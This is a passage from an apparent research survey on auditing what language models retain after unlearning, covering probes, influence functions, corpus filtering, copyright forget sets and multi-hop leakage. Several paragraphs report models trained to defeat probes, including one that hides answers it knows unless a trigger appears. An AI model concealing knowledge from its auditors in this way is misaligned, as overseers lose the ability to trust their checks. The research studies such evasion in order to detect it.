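For these layers alone, the score is 0.862/4.249, or 0.20. The full calculation gives 0.209, so by this measure about four-fifths of the knowledge remained.

The logit lens, an established tool that applies a model's output layer to earlier hidden states, gave the same example a score of 0.801 and rated the fact as completely erased at layers 7 to 13. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can shift the hidden states so that a fixed output layer no longer decodes them correctly, although the original model's remaining layers can still correct for the shift. A similar shift might explain some of PIR's low readings after RMU.

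The researchers tested the score on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, and the best threshold was 0.77. The score also increased with the amount of missing training data. Among Llama models with one billion parameters, it was 0.153 for a model trained without 10% of the forget set, 0.496 for one trained without half of it, and 1 for the reference model.

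Scores for individual facts can show uneven unlearning. In one model trained to say "I don't know", scores averaged 0.624 for yes-or-no questions, but 0.025 for people's names and 0.038 for book titles. An overall test of refusals would not have shown this difference.

The main practical difficulty is that few developers can afford to train the reference model. Without it, Lee, Kim and Jo could still rank 150 unlearned models in almost the same order by using *D*₂ alone, but they could no longer tell how close each model was to truly lacking the knowledge. These tests all used TOFU's invented authors and a one-billion-parameter model. A high score can also be misleading if unlearning has scrambled the hidden states so badly that the original model can't use them, because a decoder trained on the scrambled states might still recover the fact.

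### Information shared before and after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask how much information about the forget set survives, measured in bits. Let *Y* record whether a text belongs to the forget set, *B* be the original model's hidden state for that text and *U* the unlearned model's. The information that each hidden state gives about *Y* has two parts:

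I(*Y*; *B*) = found only in the original + shared

I(*Y*; *U*) = found only in the unlearned model + shared

Goel and colleagues call the first part of the top line "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they train one probe on each model to predict *Y* and require the two probes to agree. The estimate is the initial uncertainty about *Y* minus the probes' average loss. If half the texts belong to the forget set, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.6 bits would give an estimate of 0.4 bits of residual knowledge.

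The table gives the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the forget set had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. This control shows that the probes weren't just recognising the forget set from its wording.

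The amounts are less reliable than the ranking. Every method started from the same original model, so the sums in the last column should all equal I(*Y*; *B*), but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. The estimate of shared information is also a lower bound, so better probes might find more.

Residual knowledge shows that the model still treats a text as part of the forget set, but not that it can recall facts from the text, such as an author's birthplace. Still, models with more residual knowledge tended to recover more under further training, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

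RMU had the least residual knowledge here, and recognition fell close to baseline after RMU in two of Dingeto's models. But in the study by Lee, Kim and Jo, RMU's selected configuration had a depth score of 0.667, below the dividing line of 0.77, and the trained decoder detected more leakage after RMU than its multiple-choice score indicated. These studies used different models and forget sets, but a developer could reach different conclusions about RMU by choosing a different reader.

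### Concepts stored in the parameters

Parameters, unlike hidden states, stay the same whatever the prompt. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look for concept vectors, which are sets of parameters that encode a particular concept. To interpret such a vector **v**, they project it onto the model's vocabulary. In its simplest form, this means multiplying it by the output matrix:

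token scores = *W*·**v**

If the highest-scoring words include "Hogwarts" and "wizard", the vector probably relates to Harry Potter. Hong and colleagues located vectors for hundreds of concepts in two open models and compared them before and after unlearning. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. When they disabled the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. This is causal evidence that the vectors had stored something the model used.

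*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of reading to remove concepts. One parameter vector can contribute to several concepts, so the paper's method, PISCES, works with the simpler features that make up each vector. It first identifies the features that represent the target concept. It then separates the vectors into their features, edits the vectors in which the target's features are strongly active, and writes the edited vectors back into the model.

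Reading parameters is appealing for an inventory because nobody has to ask the right question first. But a vector that promotes words about Harry Potter doesn't show which facts the model knows about him. This kind of search could also easily miss knowledge that has no clear vector of its own, such as an obscure person's address.

### Positive and negative readings

If any of these methods fails to find the knowledge, the model may still contain it, just as it may when a linear probe fails. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial network, where stronger probes still found information about a feature after training had suppressed that feature in the output.

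Positive readings are stronger evidence that knowledge is present, but they still need a control. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised from similar passages it had not, then tested them on a memorised passage left out of the probes' training. To allow for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of probes that separated two sets of unmemorised passages. The remaining accuracy advantage averaged 0.323 in a small Pythia model and 0.188 in a version with random parameters, which had learned nothing. More than half of the apparent memory signal could therefore come from the model's architecture.

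Low probe accuracy can also be mistaken for erasure. Suppose a probe has to choose between "memorised" and "not memorised" and is right only 10% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would make them right 90% of the time, so the probe is still picking up the difference. Rupa and Andy found such reversals after training models to suppress what a probe reads. They recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy, and comparing it with results for shuffled labels.

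Training a model to defeat a probe also makes that probe less useful as a test. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model to defeat decoders like their own, so a low decoder score after PARS is weak evidence of erasure. PARS also did better than the other methods on several tests that its training didn't target. However, its leakage score over 64 sampled answers on MUSE's news articles was still 80.6, compared with 96.4 before unlearning.

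A model can be trained to evade a probe completely. Dingeto trained one whose recognition score fell to the baseline for unknown items, and stronger probes did no better. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained a trigger, but only 11% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have been avoiding answers it knew.

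## Tracing knowledge to the training data

Training a model to evade a probe doesn't alter the documents it learned from. A developer who still has those documents can look for unwanted knowledge there, but tracing a fact to its source can mean answering any of three questions:

- Which documents state the fact?
- Which documents caused the model to give it as an answer?
- Which documents would a filter flag?

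Suppose a training corpus contains a biography of Oasis that names the Boardwalk as the venue of their first gig, and thousands of pages that mention the Boardwalk alongside other Manchester bands. Only the biography states the fact, but the other pages may have done more to make the model likely to answer "the Boardwalk". A filter that searches for the word "Oasis" would flag the biography and pages about desert springs, but miss the pages about other bands.

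*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, the search for documents that support an output, from contributive attribution, the search for documents that shaped it.

### Search and classification

Text search is the simplest way to find documents that state a fact. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. An exact-match index finds every occurrence of a given string. Embedding search compares meanings, so it can find a passage that states the fact in different words.

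A classifier is better for finding documents about a whole subject than documents that contain a single fact. The developer trains it on examples of wanted and unwanted text, then uses it to estimate the probability that each document in the corpus is unwanted.

None of these methods needs the language model, so they work even if it refuses to answer. However, they cannot show whether the model learned anything from the documents they find.

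### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training document were given slightly more weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this technique from classical statistics to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Let *m* be a training document and *q* a query, meaning a question together with the answer of interest. As in the earlier calculation about unlearning, g_m and g_q are the gradients of the model's loss on each. Suppose training has found the parameters θ with the lowest total loss, and the developer then gives document *m* a small extra weight ε. The best parameters move slightly, and the loss on the query moves with them:

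change in θ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g_m

change in query loss ≈ −ε · g_q · H⁻¹ · g_m

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces movement in sharply curved directions, where even a small step would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. The formula has a minus sign because training lowers the loss on *m*. If the result is negative, extra weight on the document makes the answer more likely. Without H⁻¹, the formula is the inner product used to describe the spread of forgetting, with the sign reversed.

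In an invented model with two parameters, the query's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The first parameter affects every question about where a band first played, and the second is more specific to Oasis. The scores in the table leave out −ε, so a higher score means the document supports the answer more.

| Document | Gradient | Inner product | With curvature | With curvature and equal lengths |
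|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography of Oasis | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Very long page of club listings | (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Quiz about other bands' first gigs | (4, −1) | 7 | 1 | 0.32 |

For the biography, the score with curvature is 2×2/4 + 1×1/1 = 2. The plain inner product puts the quiz first because it resembles the query in form. Correcting for curvature moves the quiz to last place, but the listings page then comes first because its gradient is large. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients after each entry is divided by the square root of its curvature. The cosine ignores the gradients' sizes and puts the biography first.

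A real Hessian is far too large to compute. For a model with eight billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion entries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, replaced it with cheaper corrections in a method called TrackStar. The program first computes a compressed gradient for each document and each query:

G = R^(−1/2) · P · (gradient / √V)

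- V holds the typical squared size of each gradient entry, which the training software has already estimated. Dividing by its square root stops a few unusually large entries from dominating.
- P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
- R approximates the remaining curvature. Chang and colleagues estimate it mostly from the queries, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".

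The influence score is the cosine of the angle between G for the document and G for the query. The program computes G once per document and stores it for all later queries. For 365 million passages, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

Even with better hardware, these scores would have limits. Each one estimates the effect of a small change in one document's weight, and Matlin and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify conclusions about other kinds of change, such as deleting the document. Deleting one of a hundred pages that state the same fact may change almost nothing, so a developer who deleted only documents with high individual scores could leave a widely copied fact in place. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sets up a test for such problems, using invented facts that appear in different numbers of documents, mixed with other documents that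 use the same vocabulary.

Consistent with the reversal curse, Grosse and colleagues also found that a document has almost no influence when its key phrases come in the opposite order from those in the query. The documents that lead a model to say "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" may therefore differ from those that lead it to answer "Who first played at the Boardwalk?"

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

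Chang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. They traced each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, to its ten highest-ranked passages. They used another model to judge whether each passage stated the fact. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did.

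The researchers measured each passage's influence by taking one further training step on it and recording the change in the probability of the right answer, because retraining the model without each passage was impractical.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embedding search | 82.6% | +0.54% |
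| Plain inner product of gradients | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

For almost half of the facts, none of TrackStar's ten passages stated the fact, yet training on its passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on BM25's. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

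For facts that appeared moderately often in the corpus, close to 40% of the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact. Roughly another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names involved. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from an association between names and nationalities. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a comedy podcast that was the top result for the city where Cadillac was founded.

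The measure of influence probably favours TrackStar, because both rely on the gradients of the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training and already gives it a high probability, another training step on the original source will change little. The results are therefore better evidence about which passages would strengthen an answer now than about which ones first produced it. BM25 also had an advantage in finding supporting passages, because a passage that states a fact usually contains the names in the query. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier fact-tracing tests for this bias. In *DATE-LM*, their benchmark for attribution methods, they paraphrase some of the texts to reduce it.

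In larger models and those trained for longer, Chang and colleagues found a smaller gap between the training text that states a fact and the text that influences the model's answer. The gap could be smaller still in current models, which are far larger, but this has not been tested.

Passages that state the fact are the safer choice for a forget set. The page about the Californian professor may have helped the model guess where Alemayehu Shumye died, but unlearning it would mainly damage what the model knows about the professor.

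Influence scores are more useful for finding the source of a false claim. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 queries on which the model's answer had been marked wrong and traced those answers to passages in the training data. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top passages supported the answer. Many of the answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, where the reference answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing. A developer who found a stable falsehood in a crawl or a self-report could use the same check to see whether it came from a training document.

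### Comparing the estimates with retrained models

Testing an influence estimate properly requires retraining the model on different data. In their paper on *Bergson*, a free software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2, a small, old model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the results with the predictions of four methods.

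| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, the method of Grosse and colleagues | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the training run to calculate how each example affected the result. It predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly, but it has to be in place during training. Methods that need only the finished model do better than chance, but their scores are weak evidence that any particular document was responsible for an answer.

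Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions this way.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC to find individual tokens that matter for hazardous knowledge. They started from a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strictly filtered data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the biology forget set published with WMDP. They scored every token by its effect on the model's performance on the 868 WMDP questions that are harder to answer from the answer options alone.

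To check the scores, they repeated the fine-tuning twice, leaving out 10% of the tokens each time. Leaving out the tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on the biology evaluation by 0.062, which means the probability of a right answer was typically about 6% lower in relative terms. Leaving out random tokens raised the loss by 0.003. The scores clearly identified tokens that mattered, but the model still learned most of the same material from the other 90%.

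Random removal is also a weak baseline, and a keyword list or a classifier might have found many of the same tokens. In some of Jiao and colleagues' tests, simple methods such as a language-model classifier matched or outperformed attribution, and no method was best at everything.

Other evidence also suggests that documents are too large a unit. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence scores to reduce toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21%. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this, Coalson and colleagues penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, and toxicity fell to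 between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

### Songs and books without a single source

A songwriter who asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing her lyrics can supply the lyrics, but she can't say which training documents contain them. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* using CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts and 50 books, most of them out of copyright.

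The researchers first measured how far the texts had spread. One collection they searched contained documents used late in the training of OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data. Word sequences found there cover 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" when each match must be at least five words long, and 56.4% when it must be at least 25. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, they found the words in a Python program, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a restaurant review and a page of chat-up lines.

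Lyrics can also match documents that predate the song's release. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd does, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Short matches can be coincidences, and changes in spacing or capitalization hide real copies, so these percentages are only a rough guide to where a model might have learned a lyric.

Jha and colleagues then built forget sets for requests covering up to 50 works. They did this in four ways:

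1. BM25 search of part of OLMo 3's main pretraining data.
2. BM25 search of the late-stage collection.
3. A search of the late-stage collection for the longest exact matches.
4. The text of the songs and books themselves, cut into the same passages that the test would use.

The fourth method is more a stress test than a practical option, because it gives the unlearning algorithm the test material. To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 100 characters of a work and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

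The table shows the average reduction in extractable passages for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first figure in each pair is for the requested works, where the goal is a large reduction, and the second is for all other works, where the goal is no reduction. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself in which the unwanted tokens have lower scores.

| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
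|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main pretraining data | 10.5%, 18.7% | 98.2%, 83.5% | 32.8%, 35.5% |
| BM25, late-stage data | 6.8%, 20.1% | 92.9%, 86.5% | 37.4%, 48.2% |
| Exact matches, late-stage data | 7.9%, 20.6% | 84.5%, 79.0% | 34.8%, 44.3% |
| Text of the works | 100%, 84.9% | 100%, 84.1% | 67.5%, 66.1% |

The same forget set could work very well or hardly at all, depending on the algorithm. No combination of forget set and algorithm was selective on average. Methods that stopped a model from copying most of the works requested for removal also stopped most of its copying from other works.

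A developer worried about copyright might welcome that side effect if the model could still discuss the works, and in general it could. When UNDIAL was used with the text of the works as the forget set, accuracy on questions about the songs and books fell by 2.6 percentage points, and average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed. With the same forget set, SimNPO reduced accuracy on those questions by 9.6 points on average, and by 21.9 points for one of the models. The side effect is less suitable if the aim is to grant one songwriter's request, because the results suggest that the algorithms were suppressing exact copying in general.

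Part of the reason may be the retain set, which was Wikipedia text in every run, so it didn't train the models to continue other songs correctly. Peleg and colleagues' results on the Challenger disaster suggest that a retain set of other lyrics might have made the unlearning more selective. The forget sets also differed in size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the text of the works produced 8,513 passages and the first BM25 search produced 2,901, so some of the difference in their results may come from the amount of training.

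Even finding and deleting every exact copy of a text in the training data does not guarantee that a model trained on the rest will be unable to complete it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

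The explanation was that the training data still contained a near-copy of every such sequence the researchers looked up. When they deleted any stretch of text that had just five consecutive tokens in common with a target sequence, the share fell to about 1%. Most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. Many memorised sequences are formulaic. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among them.

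Near-copies can be hard to spot. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of a new text with about half of the tokens replaced by random ones. No version contained a long run of the original text, but even a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce it word for word. The same could happen by accident if a corpus contained many faulty transcripts of one speech.

Completion tests can also produce false positives. In Jha and colleagues' study, two models gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", a Weeknd song released after they were trained, because its chorus repeats. A developer who assumed that every extractable passage was memorised would add such passages to the forget set.

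### Filters as inventories of a corpus

A filter searches a corpus and lists the documents or tokens about a subject. This list suggests what a model trained on the corpus might learn.

The first stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter searches for terms on a blocklist, which takes little computation because it needs only string matching. In the second stage, a classifier called ModernBERT checks the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, including biology texts that experts labelled as relevant to the hazard or harmless. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

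In the data for the final phase of training, the second-stage classifier labeled nearly half of the documents flagged by the blocklist as harmless. The blocklist flagged the 9.36% of documents that contained at least two listed terms, but the classifier marked only 4.96% for removal. The strict version of the filter removed all the flagged documents anyway, because O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

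Hazardous documents that the filter misses are harder to count. Documents with fewer than two listed terms never reach the classifier, so a text that explains something hazardous in plain words, or in another language, could get through. The researchers also took the terms from the forget set published with WMDP and then tested the result with WMDP questions. Good scores on those questions, and the filtered models' resistance to further training, are therefore stronger evidence about the material WMDP covers than about hazardous biology in general.

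Token-level filtering can catch a short passage inside an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some French because some of its English training documents contained a quoted sentence or two of French. A document filter would have to discard a great deal of English to remove those quotations.

The difficulty is getting labels for individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's hidden states into thousands of simpler features, and chose 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical in either of two cases:

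- At least two of these features were unusually active on it.
- At least one feature was active on it, and a neighbouring token already had the label.

The second rule extends the label from a word such as "catheter" to the phrase around it. This process was too slow to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier, with 224 million parameters, on its labels.

The classifier's labels differ from the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and the original labels also contain mistakes. When Rathi and Radford added random errors, filtering became much less effective even at low error rates. A developer can compensate by removing every token with even a modest chance of being medical, but this also removes more useful text. Larger models recovered better from this loss, presumably because they could learn the same skills from the remaining text.

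The filter had a large effect despite its errors. After training without the flagged tokens, Rathi and Radford's largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Both filters also depend on a guess about which text teaches a subject. Rathi and Radford think their classifier could miss some highly influential tokens because it detects medical content rather than influence, and they suggest filtering by influence scores instead. Quirke and colleagues' experiment with the top 10% of tokens is a small version of this idea, but it used fine-tuning data, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

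A filter can also miss facts that a model pieces together from hints in many documents, none of which would look hazardous alone.

### Who can trace a model's knowledge

Each method depends on access to different things.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Text search or a classifier | The training documents |
| EK-FAC or TrackStar | The training documents and the finished model's parameters |
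| SOURCE | The same, plus checkpoints saved during training |
| MAGIC | Control of the training run |
| Filtering before training | Control of the training data |

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle use all of these methods on their own models. Independent researchers can use them all only on the few models whose developers publish the training data, such as OLMo 3 and the *Deep Ignorance* models. For Llama and Qwen, the public has the final parameters but not the intermediate checkpoints, so, as Quirke and colleagues note, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on those models only to study fine-tuning they do themselves.

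Searching a public web crawl is a partial substitute, because most developers train on similar web text. Jha and colleagues searched OLMo's data to build forget sets for four of their six models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron). With SimNPO, these sets reduced copying of the requested works by 39% to 48% for Gemma and by less than 3% for Qwen. The other two models were OLMo models, trained on the data being searched, but their results varied just as widely, from 1% for the smaller model to 45% for the larger, so having the right corpus was evidently not enough to produce a good forget set.

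A developer with the full corpus can use less compute by tracing a smaller model first. In work on toxic language described by Matlin and colleagues, tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models with up to one billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show that the choices would work for a different corpus.

People who want their own information removed usually have none of this access. They can show that a model completes a passage about them, but this doesn't prove that the exact text is in the training data. Liu and colleagues' retrained models completed passages whose exact text was no longer there. Such a test can justify a request to stop the output, but people have to rely on the developer to search the corpus for the documents to delete.

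## Knowledge the model can work out without having stored it

Even if a developer deletes every document that says where Oasis first played, a model may still be able to work out the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that it has learned these four facts from other documents:

- *a*: the date of Oasis's first gig
- *b*: the Boardwalk's listings, which show Oasis playing there on that date
- *c*: a drummer's diary, which mentions sharing the Boardwalk's stage with Oasis on that date
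- *d*: an old advertisement in which the Boardwalk calls itself the club where Oasis made its debut

The venue follows from *a* combined with either *b* or *c*, or from *d* alone. A list of what the model has stored would contain these four facts but not the venue, while a list of what it can state would also have to include the venue and everything else that follows from its stored facts.

### Removing a premise from every derivation

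Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define what it takes to block such a conclusion. Let *K* be the facts a model has stored and *R* a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) is the smallest set that contains *K* and to which the rules can add nothing new. If unlearning removes the facts in a set *U*, it has blocked the target fact *k* when

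*k* ∉ Ω(*K* without *U*, *R*)

*U* must include at least one premise from every derivation of *k*. If the model has also stored *k*, that counts as a derivation with one premise, so *U* must include *k* too.

In the Oasis example, the derivations of the venue are {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*d*}. Fact *d* must be removed because it is enough on its own. Removing *a* as well blocks the other two derivations, and so does removing both *b* and *c*. The sets {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*, *d*} are both minimal, because restoring any one fact makes the venue derivable again.

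Removing the smaller set may do more harm. The date of the gig could help answer many legitimate questions about the band's history, while few would depend on the drummer's diary. If removing *a* ruined 20 other answers and removing *b*, *c* or *d* ruined one each, removing the two-fact set would ruin 21 answers and removing the three-fact set only 3.

The number of deletions needed rises with the number of separate derivations. Ten derivations with no premises in common require at least ten deletions. The premises may be derivable too. If the date follows from two further facts, *e* and *f*, then {*e*, *f*, *b*} is another derivation of the venue, and removing *a* and *d* is no longer enough.

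Wu and colleagues measured how many facts must be removed to stop a model from deducing a given relationship. They used 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. Under one rule, if Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. Blocking a single relationship could mean removing more than ten facts. For over half of the relationships, a search program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would block the deduction.

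The researchers fine-tuned four models on these facts and tried to unlearn one relationship at a time. When a method removed at least 80% of some minimal set, the model kept, at best, an average of 77% of all the other facts. It therefore lost almost a quarter of them, and may still have been able to derive the target relationship, since a single surviving member of a minimal set can be enough to leave a way to derive it.

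### Choosing the cheapest cut

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a program that selects facts to delete so that a model can't deduce a target fact from them. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the program searches for chains of facts that connect them, such as Arthur being the father of both. It then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every chain it found and in which the model has the least total confidence. This method tends to preserve what the model knows best, but it doesn't account for how useful a fact is, so it could select a rarely mentioned date that many other answers depend on.

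The researchers compared three forget sets for 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The table shows the results for NPO with training on retained text. The first score is close to 1 if the model has lost at least one premise from nearly every chain. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. The reasoning scores before unlearning were 0.900 for Qwen and 0.814 for Gemma.

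| Model | Forget set | Chains weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all premises found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all premises found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
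| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut weakened the chains nearly as much as deleting all the premises and did much less damage. On Gemma, it left many of the chains usable. The cut also worked less well as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods, Qwen's score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the chains behind the additional targets.

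Strict rules also leave out conclusions that are merely likely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, unlearned 200 facts in each of two models and collected related facts that remained. They asked a separate model to rate how strongly these facts supported each target fact. In most cases, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this measure than when they tested the target fact alone.

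One fact targeted for removal was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The unlearned model retained a link between the architects and Brookfield Office Properties, and the fact that this company owned the building. A separate model inferred the target fact from these two. The inference is a good guess rather than a deduction, because a company can own buildings by many architects. A developer who tried to delete every such clue would have no obvious point at which to stop.

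### Single-hop and multi-hop questions

A deleted fact can also survive in its consequences. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, published a benchmark that compares direct, single-hop questions with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts. GPT-4o wrote the multi-hop questions without stating the fact to be forgotten, and other models checked them. The questions come in six types:

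- **Chain:** on which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? (He was a citizen of France.)
- **Rule and case:** what is Harry Potter's job as a Seeker, given what all Seekers do?
- **Negated rule:** if all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and someone does not, what follows?
- **Alias:** a question about a person or thing under another name.
- **Shared property:** what do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common?
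- **Elimination:** if one candidate for Minister is ruled out, who is left?

The main set has 500 questions of each type, based on facts from Wikidata, and a smaller set is based on the Harry Potter books. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Besides the four already described, they used PALU, which makes the model less certain at the start of sensitive passages, and attention shifting, which makes the model attend less to important words in the forget set.

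How much a model seemed to forget depended on the type of question. After unlearning with a task vector, Llama's accuracy fell by a relative 59% on single-hop questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on negated rules. The smaller drop may be weak evidence of what the model still knows, because the negated-rule question above contains both of its premises, so a reader who had never heard of Dumbledore could answer it.

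The researchers then tried to recover answers by sampling five answers, repeating key words from the question, and storing the model's parameters less precisely. None of these gave the model the missing facts. The recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten answers that came back. For each method, the table averages the paper's nine results, which come from three recovery attempts on each of three models.

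| Unlearning method | Single-hop recovery | Multi-hop recovery | Results with higher multi-hop recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 60.2% | 64.6% | 7 of 9 |
| NPO | 51.1% | 53.3% | 6 of 9 |
| Task vector | 33.7% | 39.9% | 8 of 9 |
| PALU | 22.4% | 32.0% | 9 of 9 |
| RMU | 40.8% | 44.4% | 8 of 9 |
| Attention shifting | 63.3% | 59.3% | 2 of 9 |

Recovery was higher for multi-hop questions in 40 of the 54 comparisons, but the averages were close, at 48.9% for multi-hop questions and 45.2% for the others. Guessing may explain some of the difference, since there are far fewer continents to choose from than countries. The high recovery rates for both kinds of question matter more, because they suggest that much of the knowledge remained.

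Wu and colleagues used family relationships to test whether a deleted fact can be deduced from others, whereas Qian and colleagues mostly tested whether other facts can still be deduced from the deleted one. If a model still knows that Louis Joseph held citizenship in Europe after his French citizenship was deleted, it may have kept the deleted fact in some form, or it may have learned separately that he was European.

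### Facts that no document states

Each premise in the examples so far is a fact that somebody could list. Models can also learn something from thousands of hints that individually reveal almost nothing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". The place was Paris, but none of the roughly 5,000 training examples about it included that name. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out all cities within 2,000 kilometres so that no single example would reveal the location.

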